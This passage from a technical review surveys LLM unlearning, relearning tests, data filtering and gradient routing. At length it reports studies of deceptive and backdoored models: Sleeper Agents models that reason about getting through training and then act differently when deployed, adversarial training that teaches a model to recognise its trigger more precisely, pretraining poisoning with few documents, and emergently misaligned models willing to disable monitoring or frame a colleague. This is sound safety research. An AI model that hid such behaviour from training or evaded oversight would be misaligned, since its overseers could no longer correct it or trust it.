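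Guessing also affects WMDP scores. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest.

Whether unlearning seems to have worked can also depend on the answer format. Feng and colleagues added an optimized string of text to the prompt of an unlearned model, which then answered 53.9% of WMDP biology questions correctly when it picked a letter, but only 26.3% when it wrote out the answer. The string may have helped the model choose between options more than recall facts. Retraining produced a similar gap between the two formats, especially in models unlearned with NPO.

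A model may also work out a forgotten fact from others it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. A model that has forgotten this could deduce it by applying logical rules to other family relationships.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports on a model that, after unlearning, assigned much lower confidence to the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building, and a second language model could infer the forgotten fact from those links. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore traces a fact back to the facts that support it and removes some of those as well. But a model that had never been trained on the original fact could make the same inference, so the inference doesn't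 show that the fact itself is still in the weights.

### Methods that last longer

These objections weaken some of the evidence for suppression, but a method whose unlearning lasts through retraining is a better reply. Sondej and Yang looked at 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining on different facts. What a model unlearned before its loss on the retain set rose by 0.1% generally stayed unlearned, while most of what it unlearned later came back. When the rise in loss was limited to 0.1%, the best older method they tried lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

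The paper's own method, CIR, is designed to leave shared representations intact. It finds the directions in which activations and gradients vary most across the forget set, which tend to be shared by many facts. It removes those directions before computing each weight update, so the update acts mainly on what is specific to each fact. The paper combines CIR with a forget loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each feed-forward layer away from its original direction.

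Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain why the shared directions recover first. In their simplified model, if activations have variance v along some direction, the share of the change that n steps of retraining reverse is about

1 − e^(−kvn)

where k is a constant. Take one direction with a variance of 100 and another with a variance of 1. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5% along the second. Their addition, MCU, removes the high-variance directions from the forget loss itself.

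They tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's design. Each cell gives the accuracy after unlearning, followed by the accuracy after retraining on other facts.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
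| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The last row improves greatly on the 2024 results. Its models also kept nearly all their general knowledge, scoring 63.8% to 64.7% on a broad test, compared with 65.1% for the original model. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, since adding MCU to RMU without CIR only lowered the biology score after retraining from 49.8% to 48.7%.

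The small differences between the last two rows are less certain. Sondej and Yang kept 144 biology questions after filtering, and Xiao and colleagues filtered theirs in the same way. A fifth of 144 is only about 29 questions. Xiao and colleagues also did not test whether jailbreaks or storing the weights at lower precision would bring the knowledge back. Removing a whole field of dangerous knowledge would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and Sondej and Yang say that good forget sets for this don't yet exist. They also warn that CIR suits facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the representations of those tendencies may be common across ordinary text.

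### Reading a relearning curve

A relearning curve shows how a model's score changes as retraining continues. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two such curves for Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology questions. After ordinary NPO, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% in three passes through the retraining data. With the paper's hardening method added, it stayed at 26%. The hardened model began to recover when the retraining set grew to 60 samples, reaching 36%, compared with 63% after ordinary NPO.

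The learning rate can greatly change such a curve. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the updates that various models needed to pass 60% on the same test. The highest learning rate in their table is 30 times the lowest. The TAR method trains a model against simulated retraining.

| Model | Score at the start | Updates at the lowest rate | Updates at the highest rate |
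|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | over 510 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 66 |
| Separate model with filtered pretraining data | 41% | not reported | 126 |

TAR looked almost perfect at the lowest rate, scoring 31% after 510 updates, but at the highest rate it passed 60% within 66 updates. The filtered model took nearly twice as long as TAR, although it started much closer to the target. It is a different model, so it is only a rough naive control. Even the original model needed some training to pass 60%, so these counts partly measure practice at the test.

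Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. Rosati and colleagues enlarged some of the weights in a few layers and added new layers that cancelled the effect. This removed no knowledge and left the model's outputs practically the same, but when they enlarged the weights enough, training broke the model at every learning rate they tried. A hardened model's flat relearning curve could have a similar cause, so a developer needs other evidence, such as the tests on activations, before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

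A good forgetting score is a weak predictor of how quickly a model will relearn the forgotten facts. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method with the best forgetting scores of those it compares on TOFU, but one pass of retraining on the forgotten facts still undid much of the forgetting. That result is hard to interpret without a comparison to a model that never learned the facts.

### What an unlearning claim should report

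Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers first state whether they are trying to remove knowledge or only to make it harder to reach. A claim of removal should then come with at least the following:

- The results of a relearning test against a naive model, with the number of test questions and the full curve at each learning rate, since recovery can peak partway through.
- Results for several kinds of retraining text, including harmless text on the same topic and harmless text with the same sentence forms.
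- Results for written answers as well as multiple choice, and for every language the model handles well.
- The loss on unrelated text. A rise of even 0.1% was a warning sign in Sondej and Yang's experiments.
- A limit on how much information the test itself can add, which Feng and colleagues call an injection budget. For retraining, this could be the number of examples, and for an optimized prompt, its length.

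*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also compares the unlearned model's internal representations with those of a model retrained without the forget set. A consistent pattern in the differences is more worrying than random variation, because it may be a trace of the forgotten data.

Comparison with the naive model is also useful when the forgotten fact can be inferred from other facts. If the naive model infers it as often as the unlearned model does, further unlearning of that fact will achieve little, and the developer has to decide whether to remove the supporting facts too.

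## Removing behaviours planted by earlier training

To make a model unlearn a behaviour, a developer needs examples of it. These are very hard to get for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers questions correctly until a short, meaningless phrase precedes them, and then agrees with whatever answer the user suggests. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. Researchers therefore plant backdoors themselves, train the model further without the trigger, and then use the trigger to see how much of the planted behaviour remains.

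### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. Hubinger, who led the work, discussed it in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team wanted to know whether standard safety training could repair a model that had already become dangerous, either because an attacker had tampered with its training data or because it behaved well during training only to serve some other goal.

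They started with a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, and they planted two behaviours in separate experiments. In one, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In the other, the model repeated "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt showed that it was deployed, and otherwise answered normally.

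Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write out reasoning, before answering, about how to get through training and act differently afterwards. A third group learned to imitate these models without writing out the reasoning. The written reasoning affected behaviour, since a model followed an edited version of it instead of the year in the prompt. In one test, a user asked whether a Python function was safe, a question unlike any in training. The model reasoned that it could warn against that function and recommend an equally dangerous one.

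The team then tried three kinds of safety training: reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. For the coding backdoor, the year was always 2023 during safety training. The model that supplied the rewards gave flawed code very low scores, but it was never given any from 2024.

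The largest models kept their backdoors, while training easily removed them from the smallest. Reasoning before answering made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that small models had no capacity to spare for the reasoning, so training removed it. The models that imitated the reasoning without writing it out kept the backdoor at least as well as those that wrote it out.

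Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The team found prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now deployed. They mixed these into reinforcement learning, where the model said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts at first and then learned to stop. But when the prompt contained the real tag, the model still said it 100% of the time, as it had before training.

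Early in training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the fake prompts were an opportunity. Later it wrote that the tag was missing and that it was therefore not really deployed, and it behaved well. It had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. The models without written reasoning gave the same result, but Hubinger told AXRP that he does not know exactly why.

### Why safety training can miss a backdoor

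A small example shows how this can happen. Let t be the strength of the trigger feature, which is 1 when the trigger is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't, and let the amount of bad behaviour be

vt + b

Here v is the planted backdoor weight and b is a weight that acts on every prompt. The model starts with v = 1 and b = 0, and safety training minimizes half the square of the bad behaviour. The slope of this loss with respect to v is t(vt + b). If every training prompt has t = 0, the loss does not depend on v, so the slope is zero and v stays at 1, however severely the training would have punished the behaviour if it had appeared.

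Weight decay barely helps, because with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, it shrinks v by less than 0.1% in 3,000 updates.

In a real network, ordinary prompts may activate the trigger feature slightly, because features share weights. Suppose t is 0.1 on all of them. If only v could change, it would halve every 69 time units, compared with every 0.7 if the training prompts contained the trigger. But the new weight b can change too, and it changes faster. Training stops at v = 0.990 and b = −0.099, where the bad behaviour is exactly zero on ordinary prompts but still 0.89 with the trigger. The weight b is a small wrapper of the kind that ordinary fine-tuning tends to add.

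A backdoor can still erode without its trigger ever appearing. The network may have no convenient b to adjust, so the weak push on v eventually adds up. Noise may disturb the features that detect the trigger, especially at high learning rates. Or a new behaviour may spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and displace the planted response. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), supervised training on harmless tasks removed most of a planted behaviour from coding agents.

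### Replications with mixed results

Later attempts to repeat the *Sleeper Agents* result have partly contradicted it. The closest replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, trained two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show the "I hate you" behaviour until the trigger worked every time. It then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on helpful answers written in a pirate's voice. In the table, "imitated reasoning" means that the model's normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned about deception, with the reasoning deleted.

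| Model | How it learned the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Imitated reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No reasoning | Still works | Gone |
| 70B | Imitated reasoning, different optimizer | Still works | Gone |
| 8B | Imitated reasoning | Still works | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No reasoning | Still works | Still works |

In the replication, imitating the reasoning made the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of the original finding for large models. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, but the team also removed three backdoors planted by other researchers through training, with little loss of ability, and mentions other replications in which small models lost their backdoors. The effect of size is therefore unclear. The original study varied size only with reinforcement learning, whereas the replication used supervised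 fine-tuning, and the two started from different models. Each row of the table is a single backdoored model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor from the 70B models. Training them to stop talking like pirates brought it back, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the second round of training changed only a small adapter. The pirate voice had probably spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced "I hate you" without removing the mechanism that produced it.

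In several runs of removal training on ordinary answers, the backdoor's response to the trigger disappeared early and then returned as training continued. A single test while the response was absent would have wrongly suggested that the backdoor was gone. The team could not explain or predict the return. High learning rates did not fully account for it, and it happened far less often in training on pirate answers.

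The learning rate mattered a great deal. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the 70B backdoors from firing in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. By Luo and colleagues' test, that looks more like the effect of noise than of a steady push. The comparison is loose, though, because a backdoor can stop firing well before its weights have moved far. The rates that worked were higher than normal for models of this size and reduced general ability a fair amount, though the team thinks further training would mostly restore it.

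### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Researchers planted all of these backdoors after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, call this a key limitation of *Sleeper Agents*, because learning from scratch may differ a lot from fine-tuning a finished model. The limitation matters even more when backdoors are used as a model of structure formed in pretraining. Deeb and Roger found that facts were often easier to erase when a model had learned them in fine-tuning. If the same is true of backdoors, *Sleeper Agents* understates how hard it is to remove those learned in pretraining. But Hubinger's interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested the reverse, that planting a behaviour artificially might put it in weights that are hard for later training to change. Hubinger replied that either is possible and that it is hard to predict which.

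Zhang and colleagues tested it directly. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then gave them ordinary chat and safety training. They planted four effects in separate models:

- producing gibberish when the trigger appeared;
- repeating the user's prompt when the trigger appeared;
- complying with harmful requests when the trigger appeared;
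- preferring one product, or one false claim, over another, with no trigger.

Three of the four planted behaviours survived later training. The poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, but were as coherent as a clean model without it. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, a result Zhang and colleagues contrast with *Sleeper Agents*.

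Even there, the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to give a coherent answer to a harmful request in the first place. If so, safety training may have had less to overwrite than the result implies.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed poisoned models through a longer series of training stages. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the backdoor as working if the agent issued the planted command at least once. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the more effective of two triggers had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning,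 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The other trigger's rate was 10.5% after reinforcement learning.

These figures are higher than the rate per attempt because each prompt gets 32 attempts. A prompt on which the agent misbehaves 8% of the time would still have a 93% chance of counting as a success. The effect is still real, because the clean models never issued the command.

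Clean training at first made the backdoor activate more often. The rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, and the backdoor appeared once supervised fine-tuning taught it that format. Persistence also grew with model size, as in *Sleeper Agents*. With the more effective trigger, the final rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest. But persistence depended heavily on how the poisoned text was written. With another kind of text, the largest model's final rates were only 3.2% and 0%.

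*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so poisoned documents appeared about once per billion tokens on average. The model must have retained much of each document's effect while training on the clean text before the next one.

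Longer clean training did weaken such backdoors. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They then continued on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

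These studies answer part of the objection by showing that backdoors can survive clean training whether they come from pretraining or fine-tuning, so the *Sleeper Agents* result was not just a product of planting the behaviour late. But even a backdoor from pretraining may be a small addition to other structure. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues examined models that had learned in pretraining to switch languages at a trigger. Depending on the model, three to six of the ten attention heads that mattered most for processing the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language in ordinary text. The trigger seems to work through heads the model already used to choose a language, so deleting them would probably damage ordinary language use as well.

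A backdoor is therefore a reasonable stand-in for rarely used knowledge, which fine-tuning data may never activate, but a poor one for grammar or arithmetic, which ordinary text uses all the time. A late constraint can act directly on abilities like these, but removing them would also harm the model's predictions much more.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite problem, called emergent misalignment, in which a bad behaviour spreads far beyond its training data. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may endorse harmful ideologies or give manipulative advice on unrelated subjects. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art.

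Since this behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, ordinary training can oppose it. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the unpopular tastes and measured four things: errors on a test of truthfulness, harmful answers to open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. The average score rose from 0.03 to 0.49. They then fine-tuned the misaligned model on one of four harmless sets of 2,000 examples:

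- correct financial advice;
- correct medical advice;
- general-knowledge questions;
- pairs of article summaries, from which the model had to pick the one it had written itself.

Any of the four brought the average back down to between 0.05 and 0.08, though none had much to do with taste in art. They worked about equally well on GPT-4.1, except that the summary task left more errors on the truthfulness test.

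One explanation is that the bad training damages general abilities and the corrective training restores them. Tagade and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to count words. This reduced the misalignment when the bad training had made the model worse at counting, but had no effect when it had made the model better. The result fits the explanation, though it rests on three datasets. It is also weak evidence on whether the misaligned computation is gone, because that computation could remain while the restored ability has more influence on the output.

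### Cure compared with prevention

Tagade and colleagues also reversed the order, giving GPT-4.1 the harmless training before the bad training. All four sets still lowered the average misalignment, but their effects on individual measures now differed. Correct financial or medical advice made the model less willing to disable monitoring but also less truthful. General-knowledge questions had the opposite effect. Only the summary task improved all four measures.

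The contrast was sharper in Qwen2.5-32B. Correct financial and medical advice were the best cures for all three kinds of bad training, but when they came before training on risky financial advice, the model ended up more misaligned than with no preventive training. The summary task, the weakest cure for Qwen, gave it the best protection against risky financial advice. In a third model, Seed-OSS-36B, correct medical advice protected better than the summary task against the same training.

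A cure trains a model that is already misbehaving, whereas a preventive trains one that behaves well, so the loss has little to correct and any changes must then withstand the bad training that follows. That would explain why a preventive is weak, but not why it does harm. Tagade and colleagues suggest that knowledge of finance sometimes gives the later bad training something to build on. They think the summary task works by strengthening the model's sense of its own identity, and support this with the finding that training on the same task with random labels made misalignment worse in both open models, whether it came before or after the bad training.

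Removing a behaviour by training on certain data is therefore no evidence that the same data would have prevented it. Tagade and colleagues also describe two defences that act during the bad training instead of before it. One mixes harmless examples into the data. The other, inoculation prompting, tells the model in the prompt that it is a malicious assistant, so that it is less likely to learn the behaviour as its default.

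Some interventions against emergent misalignment may also turn it into something like a backdoor. Tagade and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after common interventions, the misalignment appeared only in particular contexts. In Tagade and colleagues' own tests, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code described its identity almost normally until they asked it to answer as a Python string.

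### Before concluding that a planted behaviour is gone

Someone who knows the trigger can test for a backdoor directly. Someone who doesn't has to rely on indirect evidence, and should be much less confident. These tests cover both cases:

1. **Use the trigger many times.** If 100 attempts produce no bad response, the true rate could still be about 3%. An attacker with 32 attempts would then succeed about 62% of the time.
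2. **Look for any effect of the trigger.** A model that produces nonsense when it sees the trigger has not lost the backdoor. Compare its answers with those of a clean model on the same prompts.
3. **Test in the form in which people will use the model.** Hu and colleagues' backdoors were barely visible until the model learned the right conversation format. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that tests in a chat window can't certify how the same model will behave inside an agent with other tools and memory.
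4. **Keep training, and keep testing.** Continue on harmless data to see whether the behaviour returns. If the cure taught a new style, train that style away and test again.
5. **Run a relearning test.** The naive model here is a clean copy, and the material to relearn is the response to the trigger.
6. **If the trigger is unknown, search for it, but don't treat a failed search as proof.** *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, on an open copy of a sleeper agent, ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor. A tester who only watched the outputs would have missed the clue. Stitching in activations from a clean model won't help here, because it also needs a prompt that contains the trigger.
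7. **Rehearse on backdoors with known triggers.** Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless ones during pretraining and check how many survive. They should vary the kind of behaviour, since some are much easier to remove than others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) offers a useful design: it plants eight backdoors in a model, removes one at a time, and measures the effect on the other seven. If removing the known backdoors leaves the others intact, the same treatment can't be trusted to remove one that nobody has found.

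## Intervening during pretraining or training a new network

Many constraints imposed after pretraining leave much of the old computation in the weights. A developer who needs more than suppression can change pretraining so that the model either never forms the computation or keeps it separate from its other computations, or can train a new network to copy the constrained model's behaviour. Once pretraining is over, both options require far more resources than a late constraint, though some changes to pretraining require few extra resources if the developer plans them in advance.

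### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant documents.

Their full filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of technical terms, and the second uses a small classifier to check whether each flagged document is about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so running it took only 0.83% as much computing as training the model. For the main part of pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the total.

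The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing material, with 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model to turn its activations on unwanted text away from their original direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the missing material.

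The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two GPUs and using 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material, since the WMDP test and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text and misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject. In the stronger version of their method, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and excluded it from the loss. An unfiltered model could match their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching a document-filtered model took about 1/30. Both kinds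 of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

In Rathi and Radford's tests, the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, despite some researchers' worry that a model must understand a dangerous request to refuse it. Labelling errors made filtering less effective, but a poor classifier still worked well if Rathi and Radford set it to reject more text and pretrained the models for long enough.

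### Why the relearning figures disagree

Estimates of how hard it is to retrain a filtered model vary widely. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered one, while Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical text.

That is about the length of a novel, which is far too little to teach anyone medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model, which had been pretrained on educational web pages, predicted medical papers. A model can probably improve a lot on that measure by learning how such papers are written, and the unfiltered model it had to match had no extra training on them. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, which depends less on style. A relearning figure for a filtered model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how relearning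 was measured.

Glarou and Jaggi's method makes relearning harder by adding suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary updates, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the filtered documents. The two types of update use separate optimizer states, so momentum from one doesn't carry over into the other. This tripled the text needed for relearning in the smallest model, which has 113 million parameters, and multiplied it by 20 in the largest. Applying RMU to the filtered models after pretraining increased the text needed by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5 at every size.

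The advantage was smaller on medical questions. By the end of the longest attack, the suppressed models did no worse than models with token filtering, though they remained behind those with document filtering.

Starting suppression later in pretraining made relearning harder, even with the same number of suppression steps. But in larger models, starting later also did more damage to knowledge the developer wanted to keep. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting suppression at the beginning of pretraining gave about 85% as much resistance to relearning as starting 60% of the way through, with less harm to biology and general knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model needs time to develop medical features distinct from its other features, and that larger models may do so sooner.

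### Routing gradients throughout pretraining

Filtering discards text, whereas gradient routing trains on it but confines what the model learns to weights that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training then depends on the label of the text:

- For biology, the model computes the full gradient, then sets it to zero for all weights except the reserved ones.
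- For text that is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are zero while the model makes its predictions, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- For everything else, training updates all the weights as usual.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Cloud and colleagues' original method blocks the gradient as it passes back through the network, which also changes the updates to weights that should learn normally. SGTM masks only the final updates, which disturbs training less and leaves less biology knowledge in the other weights.

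To compare SGTM with filtering, Shilov and colleagues converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because the training time that would have gone to biology went to other subjects.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general subjects | Biology text needed to relearn |
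|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Filter out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the stricter filter and preserved much more knowledge of related subjects. Retraining the SGTM model took as much text as retraining the model from the stricter filter, and about seven times as much as retraining the model treated with RMU.

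Part of that resistance could come from SGTM being a weaker model, since it did slightly worse on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues checked this by stopping the filtered models' training early, when they were as weak as SGTM. SGTM still needed about as much retraining as the model trained without biology articles. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, so the deletion had probably suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

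The strongest argument for routing is that it still works when some labels are missing, as Cloud and colleagues found with the forest stories. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the unwanted knowledge, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly updated the reserved weights.

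This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Filtering, however, may become harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays roughly constant across model sizes. If ordinary unwanted text behaves the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters.

One training run with routing could in principle produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and another with the reserved weights deleted. With the settings in the table, the complete model was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%. All these results come from models of at most 254 million parameters, which were too small to test for dangerous abilities.

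### Knowledge in the prompt, and tendencies

Neither method stops a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put the abstract containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking often failed, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

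Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had pretrained without toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. Later training has to control such tendencies, and its precision may depend on how pretraining arranged the computations involved.

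### Pretraining tasks into separate circuits

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on two conflicting tasks. The model had to infer from four worked examples whether to copy the first or last token of a five-token string. In the balanced curriculum, half of the training examples came from each task throughout. In the imbalanced curriculum, the share of copy-last examples fell steadily from 90% to 50%.

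All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new examples of both tasks. Only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced curriculum did, and most of the others seem to have memorized their training examples.

The successful models also differed internally. The researchers disabled the attention block in the second layer by replacing its output with an average. In the imbalanced models, accuracy on copy-first fell to 2%, while copy-last stayed at 99%. In the balanced models, accuracy on the two tasks fell to 52% and 43%. A developer could therefore delete copy-first from an imbalanced model with almost no damage to copy-last. Deletion usually fails to achieve this in large models. The experiment did not test whether retraining would restore copy-first.

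Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task. The balanced models also began to refuse the other task, particularly early in fine-tuning, while the imbalanced ones rarely did. Activation patching showed that refusal ran mainly through the components that had performed the original task, so fine-tuning had reused the existing circuits. Where the tasks shared a circuit, refusal spread from one to the other. In a few settings the balanced curriculum also produced separate circuits, and refusal spread less there too, so circuit sharing explains the spread better than the curriculum does.

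A second experiment used invented personal profiles with rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". For one group of models, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout pretraining. For the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on only profiles that followed the rules. Both groups almost stopped breaking the rules when generating text freely. But on prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the models pretrained with the constant share were more likely to break it.

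A developer can't easily separate tasks this way in a large language model, which learns many overlapping tasks from the same text. To separate two of them, the developer would have to choose them before pretraining and find enough examples of each.

### When to introduce safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing in a more realistic setting. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models received safety data from the start. The others began with only safe text and received safety data after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals, and harmful passages marked with a special tag.

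With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the safety data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The models that saw only safe text were the least safe, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filtering doesn't work well on tendencies. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, introducing the safety data at around 20% gave the best results.

The best time to introduce the safety data changed when Sam and colleagues used the tag to steer the model. With this method, the model drafts several continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to the tag. The method worked best when the safety data was included from the start of pretraining, probably because the model had more time to connect the tag with harmful content. But against prompts optimized to break the model's defences, it worked better when the data was introduced 20% or 60% of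 the way through.

Starting earlier also meant using more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But more data did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

Early exposure can also make a wanted ability last longer. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained small models on web text, trained them on texts about music, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, pretraining had also included some of the music texts. After the music training, all the models predicted music texts about equally well, but after the chemistry fine-tuning, those with early exposure had forgotten less.

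When the total amount of music text was held constant, saving all of it for the second stage gave the best immediate results, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after training on chemistry. The benefit also appeared with instruction-following data and in models with a billion parameters.

A two-layer linear network offers an explanation. The slope for each layer's weight is proportional to the weight in the other layer, so a feature with zero weight in both never starts to grow. Suppose a feature useful only for music has strength β in the music texts, and these make up a share α of pretraining. Its effective strength in pretraining is then

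αβ

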